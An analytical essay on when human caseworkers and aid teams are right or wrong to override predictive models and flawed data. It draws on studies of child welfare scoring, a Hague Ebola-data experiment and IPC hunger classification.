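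The Swiss model's training data also lacked the full unemployment durations of many of the people it was meant to help. The service collected data for only five months, and many job seekers were still unemployed when collection ended. The developers estimated the missing durations from similar past cases, using only administrative records. As a result, the model could not learn how caseworkers' assessments, such as those of motivation, related to long unemployment. Caseworkers may therefore have had good reason to doubt a prediction for someone at risk of long unemployment.

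A field experiment in Peru suggests that human discretion can be valuable. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes the experiment, in which managers at the country's environmental enforcement agency chose cases for some analysts and an algorithm chose them for others. The share of cases completed on time was five percentage points lower with the algorithm, apparently because managers used knowledge it lacked when assigning cases. But the algorithm replaced the managers' choices instead of advising them, so the experiment does not show how well they would have judged which recommendations to reject. On-time completion is also an incomplete measure of how well a case was handled.

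In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials who deal directly with the public. Most said they combined the algorithmic tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common approach, and few reported deferring to it. But people can report only what they know about their own behaviour, and the trained doctors in Pakistan might also have described themselves as critical users.

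### Child welfare scores and what the file leaves out

Child welfare agencies in the United States have used predictive models in conditions much like those of aid work, with heavy caseloads, little time and incomplete records. Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022) explain in *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* that agencies have the least data when someone first reports suspected abuse and during the investigation. Yet agencies make their most consequential decisions at these stages, when they decide whether to investigate a family and whether to remove a child.

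*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) draws on a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing such a model. The staff, called screeners, decide in teams which reports to investigate. They spend five to ten minutes on each case, mostly reviewing the details. The model uses 461 pieces of information, such as the ages of the child and parents and any earlier reports. From these it scores from 1 to 20 how likely authorities are to remove the child from home within two years.

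In a simulated session, three teams each reviewed seven to nine real past cases along with the model's scores. They tended to disregard a score that contradicted their intuition. One team, asked whether a low score had made it reconsider, answered, "No, [we were] surprised it is that low." On another case, a different team looked at the family's history again because the score seemed high. Screeners also said they did not understand the score well enough to use it accurately.

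Screeners can also have good reasons to discount a score, even when this may look like algorithm aversion or selective adherence. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) identify several in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*. They observed a programme to prevent falls among older people in England, reviewed 22 earlier studies and held workshops with 15 practitioners.

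**Hidden predictors** are facts that a worker knows but the model's data leave out, such as what a nurse sees when entering a patient's room. People rely less on a tool once they realise it omits something relevant. A food distribution officer may know that armed men closed the only market yesterday, while the model's latest price data are a month old.

**Mismatched objectives** arise when a model predicts something other than what the worker has to decide. Child welfare workers often want to know whether a child is in immediate danger, while a model may predict whether someone will report the family again in the long term. A child with no previous reports may have a low score but be alone with a violent adult tonight. The Colorado model predicts removal from home, which depends on what officials do as well as on the danger to the child.

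Workers may also distrust the records behind a score. Chor and colleagues note that the quality of child welfare data varies by caseworker and agency. Heavy police surveillance of a neighbourhood can produce more reports of abuse there even if abuse is no more common than elsewhere. A model trained on such reports may overstate the risk to children in that neighbourhood, and a worker who knows the neighbourhood's history has reason to treat the score with caution.

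### The Sibyl study

Zytek and colleagues then built Sibyl, a tool that explains the model's scores. Its main screen lists the information that raised or lowered a particular child's score, with bars showing how much each item contributed. Other screens let users change a value to see how the score changes, or show which information affects the model's scores most overall.

Thirteen screeners and 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience each worked with up to seven cases. The case descriptions came from real reports, but the researchers generated artificial data on the children to protect privacy. Both groups found the main screen helpful in about nine out of ten cases. The screeners reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6% of cases, and the scientists in 46.4%. One scientist did not understand a case at all and left the decision to the model.

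Screeners most often said they trusted the model because the score or its explanation matched their intuition. They gave this reason in 13 of the 41 answers explaining their trust. Such agreement gives little assurance that the score is right.

Some of their objections were better founded. One participant noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a child's risk score considerably, and wrote that missing dates could hardly be protective. In the model's training data, authorities had presumably removed fewer children from families with missing birth dates, perhaps because the agency had less contact with those families. Screeners who knew this could sensibly ignore that part of the score.

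In three answers, screeners trusted the model less because it did not account for a key fact. One screener wrote that the case belonged with the police rather than child protection services, which a score for the likelihood of removal cannot show. Screeners also noticed discrepancies between the original report and the tool's information, although the artificial data may have caused some.

The study also suggested that explanations could encourage cognitive bias. A screen showing similar past cases might lead staff to judge a child by superficial resemblance. The screeners worried about this, and the researchers left that screen out of the formal tests. A screen showing how the score would change if a fact were different can make people think that the fact causes the risk. For example, a hunger model might predict lower risk for households with a metal roof because these households are usually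 richer, but giving a family a metal roof would lower its score without reducing its hunger.

The order of a list could also matter. If the tool shows protective factors first, staff may remember them more easily and give them too much weight. The same could happen with risk factors if those come first. Zytek and colleagues did not measure these effects. They also did not test whether Sibyl improved decisions, since the artificial data had no real outcomes to compare them with.

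### A shelter worker who reads the logs instead

Staff at the largest emergency shelter in Calgary, Canada, know how subjective their own records are. For *The Human Behind the Data* (2023), Masrani, He and Messier worked with 11 of them over five months. The staff keep written logs of encounters with clients and can temporarily ban someone after a harmful incident. A coordinator told the researchers that some colleagues were more upset by yelling than others and wanted long bans that were not really justified. The contents of a log also depended on what the writer noticed, remembered and thought worth recording.

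These judgements affect the shelter's "acuity" scores, which indicate how vulnerable each client is, because the number of bans is one of the inputs. A client who happened to meet a stricter employee could therefore get a different score. One staff member who helped decide who should get housing sometimes ignored the scores and read the clients' logs instead.

The logs have the same biases as the scores, but a reader can see who wrote each entry and whether several colleagues described the same behaviour. The score combines all this into one number, so a reader cannot tell whether three bans came from three employees or from one. However, readers bring personal preferences to a long file and may remember the most dramatic entry best. Masrani and colleagues did not compare the decisions with later outcomes, so it is unclear whether the logs or the scores led to better outcomes. They also do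 not say that machine learning produced the scores.

### Asylum, resettlement and aid eligibility

Comparable experiments with asylum officers, resettlement staff or aid workers who decide on eligibility seem to be lacking. As in child welfare screening, their files often contain little information, they may never learn whether a rejected applicant came to harm, and a mistake can seriously harm the person concerned. The three reasons for discounting a score could therefore apply to them too.

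Decisions about refugee resettlement can have different objectives. A model that predicted where a family would find work soonest could help an agency choose a city for them. It would not show which families were in most danger and should leave first. An official who used a high employment score to make that second decision would be misreading the prediction, even though it was accurate.

Aid agencies may also have to deliberately leave decisive information out of their data. Reinmund and colleagues cite a public health programme in India that wanted to identify people excluded from care because of their caste. Recording caste would have exposed those people to misuse of the data. Agencies face a similar dilemma when deciding whether to record ethnicity, religion or political affiliation in a conflict. If they leave this information out to protect people, the model's predictions cannot reflect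 the discrimination those people suffer, and a local worker may be the only one able to take it into account.

Child welfare is an imperfect comparison with humanitarian work, however. The Colorado screeners worked in teams, had professional training and dealt with families in their own county. An aid worker may be new to the country, depend on an interpreter and decide alone. That worker may have less information beyond what the model uses, and so less reason to override it.

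### When overriding the model is the correct reading

A decision to override a model does not by itself show bias. It can be the best use of the available evidence if the worker knows something important that the file leaves out. Odds make it possible to work out how important the fact has to be:

updated odds = odds from the model × how many times as common the fact is among hungry families as among other families with the same score

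In an invented example, a model gives a family a 20% chance of going hungry, and the agency provides food if the chance is at least 50%. The model's odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A visiting worker learns that the main earner was detained last week. If, among families with the same score, such detentions are 12 times as common in those that go hungry as in those that don't, the odds rise to 0.25 × 12, or 3. The chance of hunger is then 75%, and the worker is right to override the model. If detentions are only twice as common, the odds are 0.5 and the chance is 33%, which is still below the threshold. They would have to be at least four times as common to justify overriding the model.

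Staff will rarely know this multiple exactly, but the calculation helps them tell strong reasons from weak ones. The calculation assumes that the model has not already used the fact. If the score already includes household size, a worker who raises the estimate because the family has many children counts the same evidence twice. To avoid this, staff need to know what went into the score. The screeners in Colorado did not know this before they used Sibyl.

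A model can also perform poorly overall. Chor and colleagues describe one used in Illinois that labelled too many children as at high risk of severe harm and missed some who did suffer it. The state's child welfare agency stopped using it because of its poor performance. Staff who had dismissed its scores would often have been right, though in an experiment they could have looked averse to algorithms.

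Correct overrides can still add up to biased decisions. Suppose a model wrongly denies food to ten displaced families and ten local families. A worker who sympathises with the local families visits all ten, finds facts that were missing from their files and correctly overrides eight of the denials. The worker visits none of the displaced families. Fewer families go hungry than if the worker had followed the model, but the model's mistakes affected both groups equally, and now ten displaced families go without food compared with two local ones. A supervisor would find nothing wrong with the eight overrides, and would see the bias only by also checking the denials that the worker never questioned.

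## How teams keep relying on data they know to be flawed

ALNAP, a network of humanitarian organisations that studies how to improve aid, asked decision-makers in eight countries to keep a diary on a phone app. ALNAP's *Beyond Assumptions* found that 81% of the 1,035 decisions they recorded involved consulting others or deciding as a group. A colleague may know something the file leaves out, which should give a team an advantage over one person reading a score on a screen. But an experiment with experienced crisis staff found that teams can notice a gap in their data and not fill it, even when the missing figures are in the room.

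### How a district with 310 cases came to show five

Paulus and colleagues had downloaded the West African Ebola records for the experiment, which they ran in The Hague in January 2020. None of the 24 participants used a predictive model. Twenty-one were experienced (the summary of Paulus's dissertation gives 22), and the other three were students, included because real crisis teams also have to absorb newcomers. Eleven of the experienced participants were analysts, from organisations such as MapAction and the Red Cross data team 510, and ten were decision-makers, from organisations such as the Red Cross, World Vision and the Dutch foreign ministry.

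The participants formed three groups of seven to nine. Each group handled one fictional country in an epidemic and had to decide which districts should get treatment centres. The researchers adapted the Ebola data and gave each analyst a separate set of files. The files had complete case numbers for all districts except the worst-hit one, for which each analyst received only one month of data out of four.

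In the fictional country of Noruwi, the worst-hit district was Niprusxem, with 310 cases. The table shows where it would have ranked among Noruwi's 14 districts in each analyst's file, based on the published case numbers.

| Month included for Niprusxem | Cases shown | Rank by total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 14th |
| 2 | 20 | 14th |
| 3 | 125 | 5th |
| 4 | 160 | 5th |
| All four | 310 | 1st |

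An analyst with only the first month's data would have taken Niprusxem for the least affected district in the country. Every file on its own ranked Lemau first, with 240 cases. Combining the third and fourth months is enough to correct this, because together they give Niprusxem 285 cases and move it to the top.

The researchers created a second gap by giving only one analyst in each group the number of beds in each health facility. The others received the same list of facilities with the bed column empty.

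### Two and a half hours of analysis

The analysts first worked without the decision-makers. They had two and a half hours to produce maps, tables or charts showing which districts needed help most. The researchers told them to expect the problems of a real epidemic and never suggested that the data were complete.

All three groups noticed the gap in the case numbers. In one group, an analyst found only the second month for Niprusxem and thought this was strange. The analyst asked the others, who had the third and fourth months. "We have different datasets!" one of them said. One group discovered the problem early and told the other two. An analyst also suggested uploading all the files to one place and merging them.

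None of the groups succeeded. Each based its maps and tables on one member's file, and so understated the number of cases in its worst-hit district. In one group, a member uploaded a file to a shared folder and the others used it from then on. This left the error in place and removed the only visible sign of it, which was the disagreement between the files.

Merging the files took a little care because each row was one case and every file already contained all the cases from every district except Niprusxem. Stacking the four files would have counted those cases four times, giving Lemau 960 cases and Niprusxem 310. Deleting identical rows could then have removed real cases, because the published extracts have no case numbers and two cases can look the same. The analysts needed to copy only the Niprusxem rows from one another's files, or add up four numbers on paper. The researchers had recruited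 people who could merge tables, so this should have taken minutes.

No group noticed the gap in the bed numbers. An empty column is easier to overlook than a contradiction, especially for analysts who are used to incomplete data. The one person who had the numbers had no reason to think the others lacked them. The groups' maps and tables therefore showed where people were ill but not how many beds were already available.

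### Sixty minutes of decisions

The decision-makers then joined their groups and had an hour to distribute a limited number of ten-bed treatment centres, represented by building blocks, on a printed map. First, one asked why some areas of the map were empty, and another asked whether the data were trustworthy. An analyst answered that the data were not very clean, that there might be under-reporting, and that group members had had different datasets.

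The answer was honest but too vague to act on. "Under-reporting" suggests that nobody recorded the cases, which the group could not have fixed, but colleagues had the missing cases in their files. If the analyst had said that three of four months were missing for one district, a decision-maker could have asked who had them. Colleagues who had missing data stayed silent while analysts explained the gaps, and the decision-makers did not press further. One decision-maker said that "indecision kills" and that people in a crisis have to decide on very little data.

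After the first 15 minutes, the groups talked mostly about where to put the centres. They still asked for more data, although the researchers had told them there would be none. All three groups used the flawed case numbers to place their centres. The paper does not report which districts received centres, so the effect of the flaws on the decisions is unclear. A group with the fourth month's figures would have ranked its worst district higher than a group with the first month's, but might have sent it a centre with either set of figures.

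### Which evidence they wanted next

People can show confirmation bias in what information they look for, how they interpret it and how much weight they give it. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US analysts before the invasion of Iraq, who settled early on the conclusion that the country had weapons of mass destruction.

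The last stage of the experiment in The Hague measured only which information participants looked for. An online questionnaire about "District X", the district their group had given the most centres, offered them ten new datasets, each summarised in a sentence. Five supported the choice of District X, for example by stating that it had more cases than treatment places, and five opposed it, for example by stating the reverse. Participants could request as many datasets as they liked but were told that they had limited time to evaluate them.

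The 17 participants in the analysis requested an average of 2.94 datasets that supported their group's choice and 1.82 that opposed it (p = .011). They preferred supporting evidence but did not avoid contrary evidence, which made up almost four in ten of the datasets they requested. Paulus and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias strengthened the participants' reliance on flawed data and can trap teams in a vicious cycle.

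The questionnaire's design makes this conclusion less certain. All five supporting datasets contained bad news about District X, such as rising infections, damaged infrastructure or infected health workers, while all five opposing datasets contained good news. An aid worker who always looks for signs of danger first would have chosen mostly supporting datasets, even with no wish to be proved right. The researchers could have checked this by asking the same questions about a district the group had not chosen. If participants had still preferred the bad news, they would have been choosing evidence against their own decision.

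The questionnaire also could not show that a wrong decision persists, because participants never received the datasets and could not move their centres. Some may have disagreed with their group's choice of District X, in which case the "supporting" datasets contradicted their own view.

### Why noticing the gap was not enough

Psychologists have long known that groups are bad at combining what their members know. They study this with hidden-profile tasks, where each person's information favors the wrong option and only the combined information favors the right one. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three judges choose between two job applicants. Applicant A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while B has three strengths and six weaknesses. All the judges know A's three weaknesses and B's three strengths. Each judge also knows two of A's strengths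 and two of B's weaknesses that the others don't. B therefore looks better to each judge, who knows of three strengths and two weaknesses for B but two strengths and three weaknesses for A.

Discussion does not necessarily help, because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. If each of three judges has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, there is a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that someone will mention a fact all three know, compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites Lu and colleagues' analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, in which information is split among group members. These groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups talked for longer and discussed more of the shared facts, but not necessarily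 more of the facts that only one member knew.

Muhren, Durbic and van de Walle (2010), in *Exploring decision-relevant information pooling by humanitarian disaster response teams*, report the first results of an experiment in which better communication systems helped humanitarian teams share significantly more information, but none of the teams found the best decision.

Hidden-profile research can explain why the groups in The Hague overlooked the bed numbers, which only one analyst in each group had. It explains how they handled the case numbers less well, because all three groups discovered that their files differed and discussed it.

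Paulus and colleagues attribute the failure to correct the case numbers mainly to time pressure. Near the end, one analyst said there was no point in starting data analysis in the last 20 minutes, with a report still to prepare. But the groups had enough time to merge the files and spent it on other things. They first tried to combine the data within half an hour. According to the observers' notes, these efforts then declined and peaked only between 90 and 120 minutes, when the groups recognised that their data were still flawed, although the paper's discussion section describes the efforts as strongest at the start.

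The analysts spent some of that time in familiar programs, such as Excel or RStudio. They quickly loaded their own files and paid less attention to how their colleagues' files differed. Once someone had built a map from one file, using better data would have meant redoing the map, which presumably became less attractive as the deadline approached.

The researchers also suspect that group members did not press awkward facts because they wanted to get along. This is plausible, but nobody measured it. Members might equally have stayed silent because they assumed the matter was settled once everyone was using the same file.

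Confirmation bias is the least certain explanation for what happened in the first two stages, because the researchers measured it only after the groups had placed their centres. By then, participants had a decision to defend, so their preference for supporting evidence may have resulted from the decision rather than helped cause it.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show which of these explanations is right. The researchers would have needed some groups with a longer deadline to test the role of time pressure, and some with complete data to test whether flawed data and confirmation bias reinforce each other. If the groups with complete data had preferred supporting datasets just as strongly, the bias would not have depended on the flaw.

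Three groups are also a small sample. Even if half of all such teams corrected their data, there would be a one in eight chance that three teams picked at random all failed to do so. These three were not fully independent, since one told the others about the problem. Each group had a single observer, who could not follow every conversation. Because the participants knew they were in a simulation, they may have thought that working with bad data was part of the exercise.

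The study's main strength is its experienced participants, who do this work themselves and used real software and data based on a real epidemic. They also sat in the same room, which should have made it easier to compare files than it is for the many analysts who support crisis responses remotely.

A predictive model could have made the gap harder to notice. If someone had run a model on one analyst's file, the rest of the group would have seen a low risk score for Niprusxem instead of a table with three months missing. However, software can also check automatically whether every district has data for every month, even when the deadline is close. This experiment tested neither possibility.

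### Why crisis experts gave a different result in a survey

In the online survey Paulus and colleagues ran in 2021, the 21 crisis experts showed no significant confirmation bias and chose slightly more opposing articles than supporting ones. The participants in The Hague had similar experience, so something other than experience probably explains the different results.

One reason is that the analysts had more to defend than the experts did. They had spent three and a half hours on the case before they saw the questionnaire, and all of them had taken part in a group decision in front of colleagues. The experts answered their survey alone in about ten minutes, and they had nothing to lose by reconsidering their decision about whether to help test an AI system.

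The subject may also have mattered. Paulus suggests that crisis experts were more critical because they already knew the debate about technology and privacy. The articles against the system warned, for example, that such technology ignored the rights of people in need. If most experts had agreed to the test, these warnings counted as opposing evidence, whereas the bad news in the Hague workshop counted as supporting evidence. A habit of looking for danger first could have made experienced people seem biased in the workshop and open-minded in the survey.

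Chance may also have contributed. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics gives a gap of about two standard errors between the two results, which is borderline statistically significant.

A larger study supports a position between the two. Heerma van Voss and colleagues compared 118 master's students with 71 analysts who assess risks such as floods, pandemics and war for a European government. The analysts were more than half of all the people who do this work in their country. They were not humanitarian staff, and the study involved no predictive model.

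Some of the questions asked which evidence would test a rule. In a humanitarian version, the rule might be that every district without rain is hungry. A dry district where people are well fed would disprove this, so an analyst should check the dry districts and the well-fed ones. Many people check the hungry districts instead. Those districts can seem to confirm the rule but cannot disprove it, because the rule allows hunger to have other causes.

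On a scale from 0 (no confirmation bias) to 1, the analysts' average scores were above 0.35 in every test, and the students' were above 0.45. The analysts did better than the students even on questions unrelated to their field. Experience seems to reduce confirmation bias without eliminating it. But the analysts had no earlier decision to defend in these tests, so the study may understate how biased they are once they have made one.

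People's ratings of their own bias relative to others were unrelated to their actual scores. Managers will therefore learn little by asking staff whether they are prone to confirmation bias.

### When a quick decision on poor data is right

The decision-maker's warning against indecision is worth taking seriously. Paulus accepts that people in a crisis may have good reasons to rely on quick rules of thumb, or may have no alternative, and cites research by Klein and colleagues on experienced firefighters who made good decisions this way. On confirmation bias, Heerma van Voss and colleagues note a debate about whether looking for confirmation is an efficient strategy for people who can process only so much information.

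Delay also hurt the response to the real Ebola epidemic. Stars and Stripes, citing the New York Times, reported that the 11 treatment units the US military built in Liberia had treated only 28 patients, and that nine of the units had treated none. Cases had fallen drastically before the first unit opened. A Liberian official quoted by Fox News said the centres would not have been too many if they had been ready when the country needed them.

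This example supports acting fast, but not necessarily checking less. The units were late because they took months to build, rather than because analysts had been comparing spreadsheets. The same case can also be used to argue against trusting poor predictions, since the forecasts that helped prompt the mission were far too pessimistic.

ALNAP's diary study offers some support for quick decisions. Humanitarian staff in the study rated their more urgent decisions higher. They also rated decisions based on experience and intuition slightly higher than those in which they had compared options systematically, and collecting more information made no difference to the ratings.

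These results depend on people's opinions of their own decisions, which they rated about three and a half months later on average, according to the annex to ALNAP's *Beyond Assumptions*. The mean score was 5.3 out of 6, and 232 decisions received full marks on every question. People who look for evidence that they were right will tend to give high scores even when they were wrong. Also, only 19% of the decisions concerned what aid to provide or who should receive it. Many of the others concerned matters such as hiring, where more data may be of little use.

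Whether to check the data first depends on how long the check takes and how likely it is to change the decision. A check is worthwhile if

chance that it changes the decision × harm avoided by the better decision > harm caused by the delay

Noruwi had 1,112 new cases in the fourth month, or about 1.5 an hour. If the groups had spent another half-hour merging their files, fewer than one person would have been infected in the meantime. They would have found between 150 and 305 missing cases, depending on whose file they had been using, and very probably changed their priorities. By contrast, about 520 people would fall ill at the same rate while a team waited two weeks for a new survey. Urgency can therefore justify working without new data while being a poor reason not to combine the data that a team already has.

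The groups could also have used a quick rule that suited their data. Each analyst could have compared the districts only in the month for which the worst district had figures, instead of comparing total cases. In Noruwi, Niprusxem would have ranked first in the first month (5 cases, against 4 in the next-highest districts), the third (125 against 92) and the fourth (160 against 147). It would have ranked second in the second month, with 20 cases against 21. The one-case lead in the first month is too small to mean much, but the rule takes about a minute to apply and uses little of the data and only one of the flawed files.

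## How expert committees classify hunger when indicators conflict

The committees that grade hunger on the IPC scale usually have a week, an experienced facilitator and a detailed manual, whereas the teams in The Hague had three and a half hours and no set procedure. But measures of hunger, often from the same survey of the same households, can contradict each other even when no data are missing. Committee members work for governments, UN agencies and aid organisations, so their grades show how such staff judge ambiguous data in their real work. However, the committees assess survey indicators and local conditions, not the outputs of predictive models.

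### From survey answers to a phase

Surveyors cannot weigh everything a family eats, so they ask short questions about diet and hunger. The Food Security Portal's *Right-Sizing Food Assistance* notes that the answers are good enough to sort people into broad groups but not to calculate how much food those people lack.

Five indicators are common. The Food Consumption Score and the Household Dietary Diversity Score measure diet quality. The Household Hunger Scale covers experiences such as going a whole day and night without food. The other two record how families cope, for example by skipping meals (the reduced Coping Strategies Index) or selling livestock (the Livelihood Coping Strategies indicator).

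A national committee, called a technical working group, uses these indicators to grade each area. The IPC's technical manual and *Inside the black box*, a paper on the consistency of IPC grades, describe the procedure outlined below.

1. Analysts gather recent surveys and score their reliability. One survey usually supplies all the indicators for an area, so the score rarely helps the group choose between them.
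2. For each indicator, cut-offs in the manual show what share of the area's people would be in each phase.
3. The group discusses these results alongside harvests, prices, conflict, weather and aid, and allows for changes since the survey.
4. Members agree on the share of people in each phase, which most groups round to the nearest 5%.
5. The area gets the most severe phase for which at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one.

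The last step is the 20% rule, which assigns an area the most severe phase for which at least 20% of its people are in that phase or worse. If half of an area's people are in phase 1, 20% in phase 2 and 10% in each of phases 3, 4 and 5, the area is in phase 4, because phases 4 and 5 together make up 20%. An area with 80% of its people in phase 4 and 5% in each of the other phases is also in phase 4. Both areas have the same colour on the map, although the share of people in phase 4 or worse is 20% in the first and 85% in the second.

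The rule applies to each area separately, so a national figure can miss a local crisis. In Uganda, IPC (2026) estimated that 17% of the people analysed were in phase 3 or worse, which is under the threshold. Yet every district in the Karamoja region was in phase 3.

### Two indicators on either side of the line

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 people, 30% are in phase 3 or worse according to the Food Consumption Score, but only 10% according to the reduced Coping Strategies Index. A committee that gives the two equal weight will settle on 20% and put the district in phase 3, which calls for urgent action. A committee that gives the coping index more weight may settle on 15% and put the district in phase 2. Their estimates differ by only 5,000 people, but a donor who looks only at the phase will see a crisis in the first case and not in the second.

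Real disagreements can be much larger. In a March 2021 assessment of Afghanistan, 15% of people were in phase 3 or worse by the coping index and 77% by the Food Consumption Score.

Such gaps can appear even in a careful survey. A family that eats enough food but little variety may get a poor diet score without skipping meals. Another may have nothing left to sell, so its answers about coping understate how badly off it is. People who fast by choice may answer yes to a question about going without food. Research for FANTA, a food and nutrition project, concluded that diet and hunger-experience indicators complement each other but are not interchangeable, and that none worked well across the full range of severity.

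*Inside the black box* reports that nearly all grades complied with the manual, but that the manual allows a wide range of grades for the same set of indicators. Committees also gave the indicators different weights in different countries, and there was some evidence that the weights changed over time in the same place. Some of this variation is sensible, since questions about selling livestock reveal little where few people keep animals. But the variation means two areas with the same grade may not be equally hungry.

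### Too many areas just below 20%

In *Nature Food*, Michelson, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, tested whether the threshold itself influences the grades. They used 9,394 assessments of areas in 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. (One of the 33 is actually a border region shared by three countries.)

Their bunching test is based on a method that economists use to find taxpayers who keep their reported income just under a tax threshold. The researchers counted how many areas had 5%, 10%, 15% and so on of their people in phase 3 or worse. They fitted a smooth curve to these counts, leaving out the percentages near the threshold one at a time, to estimate how many areas would be at each percentage if there were no threshold. The table compares the actual counts with the curve.

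| People in phase 3 or worse | Number of areas compared with the curve |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer (not significant) |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The surplus at 15% is about as large as the combined shortage at the other three steps. The researchers infer that committees place some areas just below the 20% line when they belong above it. If committees had been exaggerating hunger to attract money, the surplus should have been at 20% or just above.

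The test assumes that the counts would follow a smooth curve without the threshold. There was also a surplus at 50%, where no threshold exists, perhaps because committees like to round to half. Honest rounding could also affect the counts near the threshold. A committee that believes 18% of people are in crisis would normally round to 20%, but might write 15% because 18% does not meet the threshold. That should mainly have reduced the number of areas at 20%, but the shortage there was small. The researchers also found bunching in assessments with unrounded figures, so rounding probably does not explain the whole surplus.

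The author manuscript goes too far in saying that 46% of areas in phase 2 should probably be in phase 3. If the curve predicts 100 areas at 15% and there are 146, the surplus is 46 out of 146, or 32% of the areas at 15%. The test gives no reason to reclassify an area at 5%.

### How the researchers reached 293 million

The bunching test detects only what happens near the line. For their main estimate, Michelson and colleagues used 1,849 assessments in 15 countries for which they had the indicators the committees had used. For each area, they averaged the different indicators' estimates of the share of people in phase 3 or worse and multiplied that average by the population. The total was 293.1 million people, compared with 226.9 million in the committees' figures.

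The difference of 66.2 million is 29% of the IPC's total and 23% of the researchers' total. The claim that the IPC misses one hungry person in five comes from the second percentage. The University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity* mentions the 293.1 million alongside the nearly 10,000 assessments, but the figure comes only from the smaller set. It also counts people again each time a committee reassessed their area, so 66.2 million is not the number of people overlooked at any one time. The researchers assume that the smaller set is representative in order to apply the result more widely. The areas in it were similar to the others on most measures but had more conflict.

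The researchers estimate that bunching accounts for only about 6.5% of the gap. Most of the gap comes from areas not close to the threshold. Committees' figures were below the average more often than above it in 25 of 27 national assessment rounds, and in some areas they were 40 percentage points lower.

Nobody knows the true number of hungry people in these areas, so the gap is an error only if the average is closer to the truth than the committee's figure. IPC analysts learn not to take simple averages. One good reason is that the two diet scores often use the same questions, so an average that includes both partly counts the same evidence twice. Suppose four indicators give 15%, 15%, 20% and 70%. The average is 30%, but a committee could reasonably settle on 15% or 20% because three of the four roughly agree. The researchers repeated their analysis without each indicator in turn and still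 got higher totals than the committees did. That rules out one consistently faulty indicator as the cause, but it would not reveal a problem if the outlying indicator differed from place to place or if several cut-offs were too low.

They also calculated a total using the worst indicator in each area, which gave 488.2 million. They treat this as an upper limit because it depends on every alarming indicator being accurate.

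### A second comparison, with WFP's algorithm

WFP's own method, CARI, applies a fixed formula to each household's answers. *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems* (Rose and Collins, 2025), a study WFP sponsored, compared CARI with IPC grades in 1,044 assessments of areas in 11 countries. The table shows the average share of people in phase 3 or 4, or in the corresponding CARI classes, for five countries and for the full set. A rank correlation of 1 means that both methods put the areas in the same order of need, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

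| | IPC | CARI | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 38% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Pakistan | 26% | 58% | 0.56 |
| Ethiopia | 27% | 36% | 0.08 |
| Guatemala | 22% | 23% | 0.91 |
| Zimbabwe | 26% | 17% | 0.34 |
| All 11 countries | 29% | 42% | 0.58 |

CARI gave significantly higher figures than the IPC in eight countries and a lower one only in Zimbabwe. This supports the finding that committees tend to report less hunger than the indicators suggest, but it is not independent evidence, because committees often use the same WFP surveys and the two studies share three indicators. CARI's "moderately food insecure" class may also include people who are slightly better off than those the IPC classifies as in crisis. Some of CARI's indicators may overstate hunger. In Ukraine, for example, surveyors asked about children under five in many households that had none.

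The ranking of areas may matter more to a field office than the total. The two methods gave fairly similar averages for Ethiopia but almost unrelated rankings, so staff who switched methods could send food to different places.

### What committees do when indicators disagree

Michelson and colleagues measured disagreement in each assessment as the gap between the highest and lowest indicator. The committees' low figures fell further below the average when this gap was wider.

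Part of this is arithmetic, because the further apart two indicators are, the further each is from their average. A committee that adopts one of two indicators is two points from the average if they are at 18% and 22%, but 31 points away if they are at 15% and 77%. But if committees had no preference for low figures, those that went above the average should also have moved further from it as disagreement grew, and they moved closer to it. The researchers found no undercounting for phase 4 or worse, where they consider the guidance more straightforward. Committees therefore seem to favour low figures mainly when they have a choice about how to read the evidence.

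### Caution, pressure or local knowledge

The researchers think committees fear accusations of exaggeration. They interviewed 21 people who knew the IPC well. Many believed it inflated its figures, and none thought it was too cautious about phases 3 and 4. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, "When in doubt, they undercount." Their explanation fits the results on bunching and disagreement, but the committees meet in private and the researchers did not observe their discussions. Fear of blame would also be an incentive problem rather than a cognitive bias, so training analysts to reason better might not remove it.

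Political pressure is harder to assess because it could work in either direction. A government may want to hide a crisis, while officials or aid organisations may want a district to qualify for help. Maxwell and Hailey, cited by Rose and Collins, identified 18 factors that can restrict how data on hunger is collected and analysed. All 18 were present in South Sudan and 17 in Ethiopia, and the IPC and CARI agreed only weakly in both countries. But the IPC and CARI also agreed weakly in Burundi, Lesotho and the Central African Republic, which Maxwell and Hailey did not cover. Rose and Collins acknowledge that they cannot tell what caused the differences.

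Committees may also know things that the indicators miss, such as aid that has arrived since the survey or is expected soon. Michelson and colleagues had enough data to check the effect of aid only in Afghanistan, where the result was too weak to be conclusive. Local knowledge would have to point in the same direction almost everywhere to explain why committees went below the average in 25 of 27 rounds. That could happen if the indicators' cut-offs are too low in general.

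The bunching of figures just below 20% is the strongest evidence that local knowledge does not fully explain the gap, because conditions in a district would not make its figure stop there. But bunching accounts for only a small part of the gap. The rest could be excessive caution or a justified correction of indicators that overstate hunger, and the available data cannot separate the two.

### How the IPC has responded

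The IPC asked the same researchers to evaluate its grades before they published in *Nature Food*. According to the IPC's summary of the evaluation, committees on average identified fewer people in crisis than the researchers' reference points suggested, but there is no true measure of accuracy because hunger in the IPC's sense cannot be observed directly (reproduced by Baylis's research group, EDGE Lab, 2024). The recommendations include reviewing the indicators' cut-offs and exploring whether automated analyses could support the committees. The IPC does not appear to have published a reply to the 2025 paper.

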